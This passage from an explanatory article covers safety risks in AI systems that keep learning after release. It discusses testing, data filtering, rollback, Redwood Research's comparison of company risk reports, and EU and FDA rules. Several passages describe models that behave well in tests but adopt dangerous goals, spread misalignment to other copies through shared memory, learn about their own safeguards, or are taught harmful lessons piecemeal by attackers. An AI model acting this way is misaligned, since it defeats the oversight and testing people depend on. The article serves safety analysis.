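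Frequent tests can also lose their value if a system learns from them. Developers could prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. But if they release only the updates that pass a fixed set of tests, they will still tend to select versions that do well on those tests, whether or not those versions are safer in general.

### The last-mover advantage

Today's safety methods benefit from being applied when little learning is left to come. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it and freezes its weights, so later experience can't permanently undo the training. In a system that keeps learning, the most recent changes come from use rather than from safety training.

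This makes tests before release less informative. Automated tools can now test a model in thousands of scenarios, but the model would need realistic memories in those tests. A developer could invent a memory as large as one built up over months, but would have difficulty reproducing the chains of events in a real one, where a decision in March leads to a problem in May and a new rule in June. Testing with long memories also costs more. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough for systems with readable memories and limited updates.

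Data filtering has a similar weakness. At the start of training, developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the text a model learns from. A fixed model can still read such material in its context window, but it can absorb only a limited amount that way. A model that keeps learning could gradually acquire what developers left out, including information about the safeguards meant to control it.

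A second filter could check what the model learns after release. This would be harder than checking a customer's fine-tuning dataset, which the provider can scan all at once, because an attacker could teach a continually learning model one harmless-looking piece at a time. If the model stores its lessons as text, a filter can check that text as well as the data the model saw. Filtering could still influence a model's tendencies early in training, even if it no longer kept the knowledge out.

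### Safeguards and what they cost

Several safeguards could restore some of this protection. None of them works without giving something up.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Readable memory | The system stores its lessons as text | Some skills may not fit in text, and harmless-looking notes can still change behaviour |
| Limit on distance from the tested version | A measure of distance and a maximum | The limit also blocks useful learning, and an average can hide a rare but serious change |
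| Scheduled retesting | Access to the current versions and their memories | Every test uses computation, and a fault can last until the next one |
| Rollback | Saved versions and a way to notice faults | Copies take up storage, and going back discards useful lessons |
| Separate memories | No sharing between users or copies | Each copy has to learn the same lessons again, and testers face more states |
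| Repeated safety training | Good safety examples and regular training runs | Training uses computation and can cause too many refusals |

A limit on how far an update can move a model is useful only if the distance is measured well. KL divergence, for instance, depends on which prompts the developer uses. If an update leaves a model unchanged on 99.9% of prompts but causes a divergence of 5 on the rest, the average is only 0.005, and those rare prompts could be the dangerous ones. A limit per update also isn't enough, because many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one. The developer has to compare each version with the one originally tested.

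The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Chan raises a similar idea, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web in which core beliefs change less easily than those at the edge. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation might make a model's core values harder to change. But someone has to decide which values belong in the core, and a protected part can still behave differently if the inputs it receives from other parts change.

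Retesting would take less work if developers could check a model's internal mechanisms directly. In an example from the Oxford analysis, a developer who had found 50 internal features responsible for refusals could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. This might reveal damage before it affected behaviour. However, researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

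Rollback is practical for one shared model. Saving a 7-billion-weight model every day for a year would take about 5.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a fault appeared and then persisted, the developer could find the first bad version by testing about nine of the 365, halving the range each time. A service with a separate model for each user would have to save text or small adapters instead of full copies.

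Giving each user a separate memory keeps one user's bad lesson from reaching everyone else and limits the spread of values that Mallen describes. But it makes some of the other safeguards harder to apply, because testers would have a million states to examine instead of the single state of a shared memory. Sharing only the lessons that have passed a review would be a compromise, though it would add the work of reviewing them.

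### Why a note is easier to remove than a weight change

A note is stored in a specific place, so a person can find the line that says to run `./dev check --serial`, delete it and confirm that it has gone. The next session starts without it, and the other notes stay as they were. Deleting the line doesn't fully remove the lesson if the agent has already copied it into a summary or written new notes because of it, so the software should record where each note came from.

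A weight change isn't stored in a separate place, and later training builds on it, so subtracting an unwanted update may not work. Suppose a model with two weights starts at (1,1), which correctly gives 2 for task A's input of (1,1). Training on task B adds an update of (2,0), which moves the weights to (3,1), and the model now gives 4 for task A. Retraining on A moves the weights to (2,0), which gives 2 again. Subtracting B's update at this point would leave weights of (0,0), and the model would give 0 for task A.

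Suppose the developer then discovers that task B's data was bad and subtracts the update from training on B. The weights become (0,0), and the model gives 0 for task A. If the model had never trained on B, it would still have weights of (1,1) and give the right answer. The retraining on A was partly a response to the damage from B, so subtracting B's update leaves a correction for damage that no longer exists.

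A developer can reliably undo a bad update by returning to a version from before it and repeating the later training without it. This requires the old weights, the later data and enough computation. A separate adapter is easier to remove, provided that the developer hasn't merged it into the weights or trained other updates on top of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery. The comparison fits an old, merged update but is too pessimistic for a recent one that the developer can simply reverse.

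### What developers report

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will probably not give the public access to agents whose weights can change without limit. They might use such agents internally and release tested snapshots of them. That would protect customers better than employees, and would make it more important for companies to assess their internal use.

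Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examines how well companies assess the risk that a model could behave well in tests but occasionally adopt a dangerous goal during real work, perhaps because a task is unusually ambitious. A copy that adopts such a goal could then influence others through shared code, memory files or altered instructions, even if the model's weights are fixed. Redwood's example of a trait spreading during use is xAI's Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

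Of the five company documents that Redwood compared, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread:

| Model | What Redwood found |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Discusses the spread of misalignment during deployment |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Assesses the overall risk of losing control, but not spread |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gives relevant evidence, for example on monitoring, but no analysis of spread |
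| Gemini 3.1 (Google DeepMind) | No substantive analysis of losing control |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No substantive analysis of losing control |

Anthropic was not worried about misalignment spreading, mainly because it judged that Mythos is not good enough at making and secretly carrying out long-term plans. Redwood Research largely agrees and considers such spread quite unlikely with current models, but it expects models to gain this ability soon. It also criticises Anthropic for leaving the threat out of its overall risk assessment. Redwood thinks the absence of such spread in earlier models becomes weaker evidence of safety as models become more capable.

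Redwood recommends that Anthropic assess whether a model's motivations remain stable throughout deployment instead of assuming they do. The comparison covers only what companies chose to discuss in these documents, and they may have done other work privately. Companies have also released newer models since, so the comparison may not reflect their latest reports.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

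The EU AI Act's rules for learning after release apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include some biometric systems and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. For example, a hiring tool might recommend mostly men, and then learn from the records of those the company hires that men suit the job.

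A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the original assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

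The exception suits a system that adjusts within known limits, such as a machine that recalibrates a sensor. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because its provider can't list in advance everything users will teach it. The provider might describe a range of permitted behaviour and promise that the assistant will stay within it, but the article does not explain how specific the description must be.

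These rules have changed little, but their timetable has. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It replaces a different paragraph of Article 43 and leaves the exception for learning systems in place. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to these dates:

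- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same new dates. The postponement does not name the section of the Act that contains Article 43, but the assessment described in that article checks compliance with postponed requirements. The rule on learning systems will therefore probably matter in practice only from the later dates.

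Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear when gradual learning would count as such a change. The Act also relies on monitoring after release. Its recitals, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, describe this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

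The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. When a manufacturer applies for authorisation of a device that uses AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. As with the EU's exception, this works best when the developer knows beforehand what the system should learn.
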